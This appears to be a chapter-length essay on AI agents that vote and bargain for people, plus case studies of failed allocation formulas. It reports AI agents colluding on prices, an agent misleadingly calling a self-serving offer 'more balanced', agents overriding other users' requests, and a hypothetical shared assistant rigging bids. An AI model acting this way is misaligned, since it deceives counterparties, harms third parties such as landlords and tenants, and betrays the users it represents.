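An AI proxy could vote on behalf of a tenant who has no time to read the proposals. Its usefulness depends first on whether it would vote as she would.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this with data from 267 participants in an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They had compared pairs of policies drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. He trained six language models on the choices of half the participants, together with details such as age, education and political orientation. Each model then predicted the other half's choices from the same kinds of personal details.

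The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models did better than a rule that assumed people always choose their own side's proposals. They could also partly predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which such a rule cannot do. But all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than people without one. Gudiño-Rosero first published these results in 2024, and the models are older than that.

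An accuracy of 76.7% is too low for a close vote in a small group. If twelve proxies with that accuracy voted on the courtyard and erred independently, the seven tenants who want parking would win only about 51% of the time. The garden would win 23% of the time, and the vote would be tied the rest of the time.

Predictions are more useful for estimating what a large group wants. Gudiño-Rosero used a random 5% of the 267 participants to estimate how popular each proposal was with the whole group. The sample alone accounted for about 30% of the variation in popularity, and adding a model's predictions for some of the other participants raised that to about 75%.

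Mistakes in a large group tend to cancel out when they are random, but not when they all go the same way. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to predict how 5,141 Americans had voted in the 2020 presidential election. Both models were right about 85% of the time, and Claude's estimate of the overall Democratic share was off by only 3.1 points. But Claude underestimated that share by 10.6 points among men and by 10.8 points among people with at most a high school education.

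These errors are hard to fix. Leaving gender out of the profiles cut Claude's largest gender error by 42%, but leaving out race made its racial errors worse. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community raised the largest racial error in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points. That error was for Native American voters, and there were only 89 of them, so the exact figures are uncertain.

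### Should a proxy vote as she would, or as she should?

A political representative can act as a delegate, who votes as her constituents would, or as a trustee, who votes for what she thinks is best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgement as well as his effort.

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared the two roles using 100 invented voter profiles and four language models. As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no", over the short and long term, and voted for the option with the higher total. They also asked each model for its own view of every policy.

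When trustees gave most weight to the long term, they moved towards expert opinion on questions where experts largely agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On contested questions they moved towards the model's own view. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

The shift varied widely between groups. On contested questions, delegates for Republican profiles agreed with the model's own view 19% of the time, while trustees did so nearly 62% of the time. For Democratic profiles, agreement fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. It rose from 54% to 76% for profiles with incomes under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those with incomes over $100,000. Because the voters were invented, the experiment cannot show whether the trustees served anyone's interests.

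A trustee could still advise a tenant, for example by telling her that paving may raise her heating bill or flood her storage room. But if it casts her vote against her wishes, the ballot no longer records her view. When many people use trustees built on the same model, votes reflect that model's opinions without those people intending it. A proxy should therefore act as a delegate unless its user has knowingly asked for something else.

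### Shareholders who don't vote

The case for proxies is stronger where people rarely vote. Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote on their behalf at company meetings. When Vanguard, a large fund manager, let some investors choose among ready-made voting policies, only 2% of those eligible signed up.

In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose giving each investor an AI proxy that learns from her stated preferences. The proxy would estimate the probability that she supports each proposal. The fund would add up these probabilities, weighted by how much each person has invested, and either split its votes in that proportion or follow the majority.

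Small design choices can change the result of a vote. Suppose three investors hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a fund, and their proxies estimate that they are 90%, 40% and 20% likely to support a proposal. Weighting these probabilities by each investor's share gives 61% support. If the fund first rounds each probability to a yes or a no, only the first investor counts as a supporter, and the vote ties at 50%.

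The proxies would explain their votes, and investors could correct them. Fulay and colleagues have proposed this system but not tested it. They acknowledge that the law is unclear about who is responsible when a proxy misrepresents an investor, and that people may pay even less attention once a proxy votes for them. But a proxy that is usually right about a small investor's views may represent her better than a fund manager who knows nothing about them. Twelve tenants who can vote for themselves have much less to gain from a proxy.

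### What people tell their proxies

A proxy also depends on what its user chooses to reveal. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model this as a game between two people. Each proxy starts with the AI's guess about what people in general want and moves towards its user's true preference as she tells it more, which takes effort. The group's decision is the average of what the two proxies report.

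Suppose two tenants set the temperature of a shared hallway, and the AI assumes people want 20°C. The equilibria are easy to calculate under one version of the model's costs.

- **Both want 23°C.** Each tenant moves her proxy two thirds of the way, to 22°C, and the hallway ends up at 22°C. Both would like it warmer, but each relies partly on the other to make the effort.
- **One wants 23°C and the other 17°C.** Each moves her proxy eight ninths of the way, because each has to counter the other. The hallway ends up at 20°C, where it would have been if neither had said anything.

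Chen and colleagues prove more generally that people on opposite sides of the AI's starting guess reveal more than people on the same side, who rely partly on each other's disclosures. Nobody reveals everything, partly because the model assumes that complete disclosure would be infinitely burdensome. The model also averages preferences instead of counting votes, so it applies better to setting a thermostat than to choosing between a garden and a car park.

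It suggests that an assistant should not treat agreement among proxies as proof that people are satisfied. If both proxies ask for 22°C, the assistant should check that figure with the tenants, who may have only partly corrected the AI's starting guess.

### Twelve proxies, one model

If all twelve tenants use proxies built on the same model, their votes on whether paving would flood the basement may amount to little more than one independent opinion. Even different models make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority answer would have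 been right about 94% of the time.

Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is 2.18. Twelve such judges would be worth about 2.3 votes, and no number of them would be worth more than 2.6. Copies of one model would probably have even more mistakes in common. On a factual question, the tenants would learn more by asking the model once and checking its reasons than by counting twelve of its answers.

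When the proxies report preferences, the majority has no correct answer to find, but independence still matters because shared errors can push every proxy in the same direction. If the model tends to assume that people like gardens, it only has to misread two of the seven parking supporters for the garden to win by seven votes to five. Running the proxies again is unlikely to expose the mistake. Qi and colleagues ran Claude five times for each voter, and it gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of them.

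The tenants have little reason to take this risk, since marking a ballot takes a minute. If some want proxies anyway, the assistant can show each of them the vote her proxy is about to cast and count it only after she confirms it.

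## Acting for several people inside the same market

An assistant may still have a part in a dispute after sending it to a procedure. If the building auctions its three parking spaces, many of the seven tenants who want one will ask the assistant to bid for them, and it will then represent people who are competing with each other. An agent that negotiates for one user can treat the person on the other side as a third party, to whom it owes honesty but not loyalty. The assistant can't do this with the tenants it bids for, because each of them is its principal.

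### One agent on both sides of a deal

Suppose a tenant would sublet her parking space for anything above $40 a month, and a neighbour would pay up to $60. Both tell the assistant their limits and ask for a good price. The assistant can see that they should make a deal, but it can't bargain hard for both, because every dollar it saves the neighbour comes from the tenant. If it picks $50, it is adjudicating how they divide the $20 difference, perhaps without either realising.

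Estate agents have long had similar problems. In *Kelly v Cooper* (1993), an agency was selling two neighbouring houses in Bermuda for different owners. The businessman Ross Perot agreed to buy one and then made an offer for the other. The agency didn't tell the second owner about the first sale, although he might have held out for more if he had known that Perot wanted both houses. He sued, but the Privy Council ruled against him, reasoning that people who hire an estate agent know that it also acts for competing sellers and has to keep their information confidential.

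Before the assistant asks any of the building's tenants for their bidding limit, it should tell them that it also acts for their rivals, which they may not know. It should also tell them what it will keep from them and whether it is running the auction as well as bidding in it.

The assistant should then take each tenant's instructions separately and keep them apart. It can leak a secret without stating it. If a tenant asks whether $55 will be enough and the assistant suggests going a little higher, it may have given away a rival's bid. A separate copy of the model could bid for each tenant, with no access to what the other tenants have said. This is safer than telling one copy to be discreet, since some of the models Yang and colleagues tested became worse at keeping secrets as a conversation went on.

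Some conflicts are too direct for these precautions. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may sometimes represent clients with conflicting interests if they give informed consent in writing. But the lawyer may not represent one client in a claim against another in the same lawsuit, even if both agree. In the ceiling dispute, the assistant should likewise not argue for both neighbours. It also cannot drop one and argue for the other, because it would still know what the first had told it in confidence. It should argue for neither and suggest separate advisers.

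How much the clients' interests clash inside an auction also depends on the rules. If winners pay their own bids, the assistant can help one tenant by using what it knows about the others' bids. It could save the tenant who values a space at $90 a lot of money by bidding just above the fourth-highest bidder's limit, but only by using what that bidder told it in confidence. If winners pay the highest losing bid, each tenant does best to bid her true value, so the assistant can enter seven honest bids without using one tenant's information to help another. The same applies to rankings in a strategy-proof matching system. A group that expects to share an agent therefore has an extra reason to choose a strategy-proof mechanism.

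### Stronger agents got better prices

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents then haggled with one another on Slack without consulting their users again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

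Those deals came from a market in which every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. Anthropic also ran three other versions, and in two of them each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its user roughly an eighth of that, whether buying or selling. The same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. The averages may overstate Opus's bargaining skill, because Opus agents may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

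Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

That is a worrying result, but averages on such a scale can hide unfair deals. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 meant unfair to the seller, someone whose agent paid too much for one thing and charged too little for another could report two unfair deals that averaged 4. A separate question asked participants to rank the versions by everything they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance could easily produce that split, but a real difference could also go undetected in a group this small.

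Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from their higher asking prices. So a tenant with a weak agent probably can't make up for it with tougher instructions.

Tomašev and colleagues warned that better proxies might win more even if everyone started with the same number of tokens. An assistant that represents rivals should at least give them all the same model. If one tenant could pay for a stronger model, money would again influence who wins a token auction.

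### What an agent learns from a short chat

Good bargaining doesn't help much if the agent doesn't know what its user wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their tastes.

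The agents put 61% of the 45 possible pairs of ten books in the same order as their users did. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But guessing would get half the pairs right, so the conversation helped the agents order only about five more pairs correctly.

The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because of what they didn't know about their users. Anthropic also re-ran each office's market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

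A short interview can miss facts that an agent needs. In Project Deal, one participant's agent judged his taste correctly but didn't know what he owned, so it bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

A better mechanism doesn't correct an agent's wrong guess about what its client values. Suppose two tenants value a parking space at $60 and $50, but their agents guess $45 and $55. In a second-price auction, each agent does best to bid its guess, so the second tenant wins and pays $45. The space goes to the tenant who values it less, even though the auction followed its rules. The assistant can do more for its clients by asking them another question, or by showing them their bids before submitting them, than by refining its tactics.

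### One agent each, or one for everyone?

Giving each user a separate agent protects their secrets, but the agents may coordinate badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where users had to share something, such as a budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone.

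The agents' failures varied a lot with the model and the setting. Some teams stalled as they grew. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. When agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages. This fixed more of the failed orders than rerunning them did.

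This is good evidence for using one shared agent when people mostly need to coordinate, but weaker evidence about rivals in an auction, who have more reason to hide their limits from one another. The building could therefore use a single agent to plan a shared meal and separate copies to bid for parking. A fixed rule would combine the bids, so the copies wouldn't need to negotiate.

### When agents know each other's limits

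The assistant might hope to avoid the problem of secrets by telling every agent what every tenant would pay. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such openness by running ten models through three kinds of market. They varied how much each agent knew about the others but kept the rules and the agents' instructions the same. Every agent had to seek the largest gain for its own side.

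In the trading game, two agents held different amounts of two goods and could negotiate a swap. With "coarse" information, each agent knew which good the other valued more, and with "full" information, it knew exactly how much the other valued each one. In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without seeing anyone else's. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least the asking price. Here, coarse information gave the order of the buyers' values and the sellers' costs, and full information gave the exact amounts.

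The table shows how much of the possible gain from trade the agents achieved.

| Market and model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Trading, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trading, GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trading, GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trading, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction, GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
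| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

More information helped some models find better trades, but it also showed agents how far they could push the other side. In one conversation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5, the agents swapped two units for two when they had coarse information, which achieved the largest possible total gain. With full information, one agent gave up one unit and got two, which was better for its own side but achieved only 75% of the possible total. Sonnet still gained from full information on average, because without it the agents often missed good trades altogether.

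The auctions failed for a simpler reason. Buyers and sellers each tried to get most of the gain from trading, and neither could revise a price afterwards. Suppose a seller's cost is $40 and a buyer would pay $80. If both know this, the seller may ask for $75 and the buyer may offer $45, so they don't trade and lose the $40 gain. In the experiment, when the models had full information, all ten asked for more above their costs as sellers, and nine offered further below their values as buyers. The auction still paired buyers and sellers who would have gained from trading.

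Full information also changed how agents shared the gains when they bargained over a single item. With four messages allowed, two copies of GPT-5.1 reached agreement 93.3% of the time under full information, up from 70% when they knew only whether a worthwhile price existed. Erdogan and colleagues scored the balance of each agreement with

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²,

where v is the buyer's value, c the seller's cost and p the price. An equal split scores 1, and a deal that gives one side everything scores 0. With a cost of $40 and a value of $80, a price of $60 scores 1 and a price of $75 scores 0.44. GPT-5.1's average score among completed deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. When only one offer was possible, a GPT-5.1 seller with full information took 97.3% of the gain if it made the offer and 0.4% if it had to respond to one.

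Some of the agents' arguments were misleading too. One copy of GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced", although the offer raised that copy's share of the gain from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other copy objected, and they agreed on a more even deal.

When agents could trade ten goods instead of two, the exact values became more useful. Nine of the ten models did better with full information than with coarse information, and GPT-5.1's share of the possible gain rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. There were far more possible swaps, so an agent could no longer find the best ones from a ranking of the other side's preferences alone.

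In a further test, a mediator trying to maximise the total gain proposed deals that both sides could accept or reject. Full information helped the mediator come close to the best possible result, even in markets where agents bargaining directly did better with coarse information. But Erdogan and colleagues gave the mediator the true values. A building's assistant would have to get them from tenants, who might exaggerate, so the test supports mediation more strongly when someone can check the facts.

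### Haggling one cent at a time

In the auctions that Erdogan and colleagues ran, each trader could name a price only once. Economists have much more faith in the continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers keep improving their offers until somebody accepts. Stock exchanges use versions of it. In 1962 Vernon Smith showed that traders in such auctions who knew only their own price limits would quickly settle near the price that balances supply and demand.

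Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated his experiment with AI agents. Eleven buyers had maximum prices from $0.75 to $3.25, in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers had minimum prices at the same values. In equilibrium they would make six trades at $2. Each market ran for five rounds, and each model traded in ten markets.

The next table shows the last round. Price spread is how far prices were from $2, as a percentage of $2, so lower is better.

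| Traders | Trades | Price spread | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 28.1% | 72% |
| People in Smith's experiment | 6 | 3.5% | Not reported |

Only GPT-5.4 mini steadily approached the equilibrium as people did, and it was still far from it after five rounds. GPT-5.4 agents mostly improved their offers by a cent at a time and waited for the other side to move toward their price. Many rounds reached the 300-turn limit before traders who could have made a good deal did so. A longer limit might have helped, but a market this slow is less useful when people are waiting for it.

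When the other side made the first offer, GPT-5.4 agents also gave up their bargaining position by opening at exactly their own limit in all but one case. If a tenant told such an agent "up to $60, but try for less", its first bid might be $60.

Struski and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to compare model sizes, so the smaller model's success may not generalize. The models are also from early 2026. Still, the result weakens the common argument that markets work well even when nobody in them knows very much. Smith showed this for people, but it doesn't necessarily hold for their agents.

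### Ranking instead of haggling

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compares free negotiation with central matching more directly. Agents had to form pairs in settings described as a labour market, high-school admissions or nursery places. In some markets they negotiated among themselves, and in others they submitted rankings to a matching system.

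The central systems generally produced more efficient and more stable results. A matching is stable when no two participants prefer each other to their assigned partners. In a labour market, an unstable matching gives some worker and employer a reason to leave their assigned partners for each other.

Hoshino and colleagues also found that agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people did in comparable experiments. People often misreport even when honesty is their best strategy, because they distrust the system or don't understand it. An AI proxy that submits the true ranking could protect its user from that mistake.

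But the agents did not always report their preferences more truthfully under top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, than under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which is not. The latter starts from deferred acceptance and removes some of its inefficiencies. In the school example where student 1 preferred B and student 2 preferred A, deferred acceptance gave each the other's favourite. This happened because student 3 displaced student 1 from B and then lost the seat herself. If student 3 agrees to give up her priority at B, students 1 and 2 both get their favourites and she still ends up at C.

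The evidence against free bargaining is fairly consistent. Agents got better results by submitting rankings to a central system, and a neutral mediator with accurate information did better than agents who bargained directly. But the double auction performed poorly despite its strict rules, probably because it leaves agents to decide how long to hold out for a better price. The one-shot auctions created a similar temptation, since each trader's price affected what she paid or received.

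These experiments therefore support using mechanisms in which an agent only has to report what its user wants. Neither auction experiment included a strategy-proof auction, so they don't show how much one would help. No mechanism can make up for an agent that has misunderstood its user. For the building's parking, the assistant should prefer a sealed auction with an honest best bid, or a simple ranking, to letting seven agents haggle.

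### How a shared agent can become a cartel

Strategy-proof auctions have a weakness when one agent bids for everybody. In the parking auction, the three winners each pay $50 because the fourth-highest bid is $50. To save its clients money, the assistant could enter zero for the four losing tenants. The same three would win, they would pay nothing, and the landlord would lose $150.

No client would have reason to complain, but the assistant would have organised a bidding ring, and bid rigging is a crime in the United States. The landlord can limit the damage by setting a minimum price, but is better protected if the assistant enters each client's bid as given, without adjusting it to help another client.

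A pricing system that serves competing sellers can cause the same problem. Suppose two landlords each own 100 similar flats and can charge $1,800 or $2,000 a month. The table shows how many flats one landlord lets and the landlord's monthly income.

| | Rival charges $1,800 | Rival charges $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Charges $1,800 | 95 flats, $171,000 | 100 flats, $180,000 |
| Charges $2,000 | 78 flats, $156,000 | 88 flats, $176,000 |

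A landlord earns more by charging $1,800 whatever the rival does, so separate advisers would each recommend $1,800. A single adviser that wanted the highest total income for its clients would recommend $2,000 to both, raising the total from $342,000 to $352,000. Tenants would pay more and fourteen fewer flats would be occupied. The landlords wouldn't have to speak to each other, or even know that they had the same adviser.

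In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued the software company RealPage, accusing it of enabling something like this. According to their complaint, competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their rents and leases, and its software used the data to recommend rents to all of them. RealPage denied that its products harmed competition and said that landlords were free to reject the recommendations. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing algorithms cost tenants in the affected flats an average of $70 a month.

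In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, which needed a judge's approval. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to set current rents and could train its models only on private data at least a year old. It would also change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents and accept a court-appointed monitor. It admitted no wrongdoing. In a separate class action by tenants, more than two dozen companies had by then agreed to pay a total of over $141 million. New York passed a law in October 2025 against using algorithms to coordinate residential rents.

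In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had not restrained trade just by licensing the same pricing software. The guests who sued did not argue on appeal that the software pooled the hotels' confidential information. An agent acting for several competitors therefore runs the greatest risk when it uses one competitor's confidential information to advise another.

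Separate agents may also learn to keep prices high without sharing secrets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market. The agents priced above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to their instructions greatly affected how far above it they went. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also reports collusion in experiments with groups of Claude agents.

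High prices alone don't prove collusion. Struski and colleagues point out that the usual test assumes honest competitors would reach the equilibrium price, but the agents in their study often didn't. GPT-5.4 mini traded above $2 on average in every round, while GPT-5.4 traded below it in three rounds of five. Some studies also treat repeated one-cent price cuts as a sign of collusion, but in this market the cuts may have come only from agents copying one another's offers.

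A building's assistant could accidentally cause this problem on a small scale. Suppose three tenants sublet their parking spaces to people who work nearby, and each asks the assistant what to charge. It might easily recommend the same high price to all three. It should instead advise each tenant separately, using public prices and that tenant's own circumstances, and leave out the other tenants' plans.

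## What failed algorithmic allocations show

Hospitals, exam regulators and housing agencies often ration things with a formula that gives people points for facts such as age or illness and puts those with the most points first. Such a formula can be wrong about people in ways that a lottery or an auction cannot. It can still look like a procedure an agent might defer to, because it is fixed in advance and a computer applies it to everyone in the same way.

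### A ruling made in advance

Suppose the building's assistant gives out parking spaces by points: five for trouble walking, three for night work, and one for each year in the building. The assistant has no discretion, but whoever wrote the formula decided that night work counts for as much as three years' residence, and that a healthy tenant of six years outranks a newcomer who has trouble walking. These are judgements about whose reasons are stronger. Anyone who writes a formula to rank people by merit or need is adjudicating between them in advance, usually without having met them.

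Neutral mechanisms such as auctions, lotteries and votes allocate by bids, chance or ballots without weighing reasons, so nobody has to decide what night work is worth. The choice of mechanism still affects who wins, since an auction favours richer bidders. But a tenant who loses a fair lottery can complain only about the decision to hold it or about who could enter, whereas a tenant ranked below her neighbour by a formula can also challenge the reasons for the ranking, which may be bad.

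Many procedures combine a mechanism with adjudication. Boston's school-matching algorithm was a mechanism, but the priorities it used were the city's judgements about who should come first. Feeding America's headquarters used a formula before it held auctions. RealPage used a formula to recommend rents, which landlords then used in a market.

Formulas do have advantages over case-by-case rulings, since they don't favour friends and people can debate the weights before they know who will gain. Designers often skip that debate. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers that applied algorithms to problems such as triage and organ transplants. Only about a third considered ethical issues when choosing the algorithm's goal, and very few paid attention to bias.

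### Stanford's vaccine list

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a university hospital system in California, had 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine for its first round of staff vaccinations. A formula gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). The score depended on the employee's age, how common Covid was in their job and department, and state guidelines. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) adds that employees got points for being under 25 or over 65.

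People at Stanford wrote these rules by hand, without machine learning. One resident said that residents, senior doctors and department chairs had no part in the decision.

Only seven of Stanford's roughly 1,300 residents, who are doctors in training, made the first vaccination list. Many residents treated Covid patients every day, yet some senior doctors who worked from home ranked above them. Points for age went to younger and older staff, and most residents fell in between. Residents also told Palo Alto Online that they got zero points for location because they had no assigned unit (*Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations*, 2020).

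Limited supply made the problem worse. The head of paediatrics wrote that the formula allotted most residents and fellows one of the first 10,000 doses, but that leaders had not realised almost none would get one of the first 5,000.

The residents noticed the error as soon as they learned who was on the list. The chief residents wrote that Stanford's leaders had known of it since Tuesday, and residents protested at the hospital on Friday 18 December. The chief medical officer said Stanford had meant the lists for review, but that people had treated them as final.

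Stanford apologised, dropped the formula and asked department heads who was at highest risk. By Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received their first dose. The new plan still considered age and illness but gave more weight to exposure at work.

A lottery would have done better than the formula. Even if 25,000 employees had entered a draw for the 5,000 doses, about 260 residents would have won. A draw among staff who treated Covid patients would have been better still. An auction would have favoured well-paid senior doctors, and a staff vote could have let large departments outvote the most exposed ones. A queue would have favoured people with free time. Parker, Persad and Peek (2022), in *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols*, criticised US vaccine advisers for implicitly endorsing queues.

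A better formula could have worked too. *Factors Associated With COVID-19 Vaccine Receipt by Health Care Personnel* describes a hospital that ranked staff by their exposure during patient care and let all of them book a dose within four weeks. Stanford could also have tested its formula on real staff. The Harvard epidemiologist Andrew Beam said that if Stanford had asked employees to enter their job, age and level of training, it would have seen the problem very quickly (Ross and Brodwin, 2020, *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*).

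### England's exam grades

In 2020 England cancelled its school exams because of the pandemic, but students still needed A-level grades to get into university. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told the exams regulator, Ofqual, to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years. That made high grades scarce, because one student could get an A only if another did not.

Schools sent Ofqual a grade for each student and a ranking of the students in each subject. Ofqual's model calculated how many of each grade a school should get, based on the school's past results and its current students' earlier exam results. It assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. If a class of 20 was due two A grades, the third-ranked student got a B at best, however good her work was. For very small classes Ofqual used the teachers' grades instead, and for slightly larger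 ones it combined the teachers' grades with the model's.

Students received their results on 13 August. Ofqual's interim report shows that 39.1% of A-level grades were lower than teachers had submitted. Strong students at schools with weak past results had little chance of a top grade. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so they gained more from the exception for small classes, which gave more weight to teachers' usually higher grades. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives.

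Students could see the problem by comparing their results with the grades they had expected, and they protested. Scotland had already abandoned a similar system on 11 August. On 17 August Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades and gave students their teachers' grades, or the calculated ones where those were higher. About 38% of A-level grades were then A or above, compared with about 25% in 2019, so universities had more qualified applicants than they had expected.

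A grade is supposed to record what a student has learned, and someone has to look at the student's work to find that out. Ofqual's formula instead based grades partly on how earlier students at the same school had done, which the student could not control. A market, lottery or vote would not have produced more accurate grades, because none of them can show what a student has learned.

A university place is a different kind of good, because two applicants can deserve the same place when only one can have it. A lottery among equally qualified applicants would be reasonable, and Dutch medical schools used a weighted lottery for many years.

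### British livers

Since March 2018 the UK has used a "transplant benefit score" to offer most livers from brain-dead donors. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation, adopted the scheme, and its Liver Advisory Group wrote the policy (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2025). Before choosing the score, planners used a simulation to compare ranking patients by need, outcome and benefit, according to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*. These are close to the three principles that Das distinguishes.

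*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The score is an estimate of how long the patient would live with the liver, minus an estimate of how long she would live without it. Both estimates stop at five years, because NHSBT lacked longer-term data when it designed the scheme.

The five-year limit can put young patients at a disadvantage. Suppose a 65-year-old would live one year without a transplant and 12 with one, while a 30-year-old would live three years without and 35 with. The transplant would give the older patient 11 extra years and the younger one 32. Within the five-year window, though, the older patient gains four years and the younger one only two, so the older patient gets the liver.

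Researchers found a similar pattern when they modelled scores for 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker on standard measures than those aged 25 to 49, but their median predicted benefit was 1,317 days, against 706 for the younger group. The model predicted nearly the same survival after a transplant for both groups, 1,599 and 1,573 days, out of a possible 1,826. The gap came almost entirely from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger.

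The scheme partly succeeded. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years, with no loss of survival after transplants. If older patients would die sooner without a liver, there is a good case for treating them first. But NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists two aims, to gain more years of life and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. A score that ignores everything after year five is much better suited to reducing those deaths than to gaining years of life.

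Doctors and patients noticed the effect gradually, partly because the score is hard to understand. In April 2025 seven patient groups asked for a review of how the score treats age. Their statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), describes a patient who waited more than three years and became too ill to work. A draft official review later that year recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable, let people calculate their scores and introduce appeals, according to PSC Support's reply, *NLOS*. The charity complained that NHSBT had gone more than five years without making some previously agreed changes.

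NHSBT has moved faster on hearts. On 2 December 2026 it announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week. Children had been waiting five times longer than adults. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that doctors and families had pressed for the change.

A market in livers would be illegal and would favour the rich. A lottery among everyone on the list would let some patients die while livers went to others who could have waited more safely. A lottery makes more sense between patients whose scores are nearly equal. *Lottery or Triage?* describes well-known recommendations from early in the pandemic for random allocation among patients with similar prognoses. Nobody should vote on which patient gets a liver, but the public could reasonably have a say in how to weigh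 preventing a death next month against giving another patient thirty more years of life.

### A questionnaire for homeless people

American cities have far less permanent supportive housing (subsidised homes with support services) than homeless people need. From 2013 many cities ranked people with the VI-SPDAT, a short questionnaire that gives a single adult up to 17 points for problems such as illness, drug use and repeated trips to hospital. A score of 8 or more usually put someone in line for this housing.

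OrgCode Consulting and Community Solutions created the VI-SPDAT questionnaire. The federal housing department required local networks of homelessness services to use a standard assessment but did not tell them which one. Many chose the VI-SPDAT because it was free and quick.

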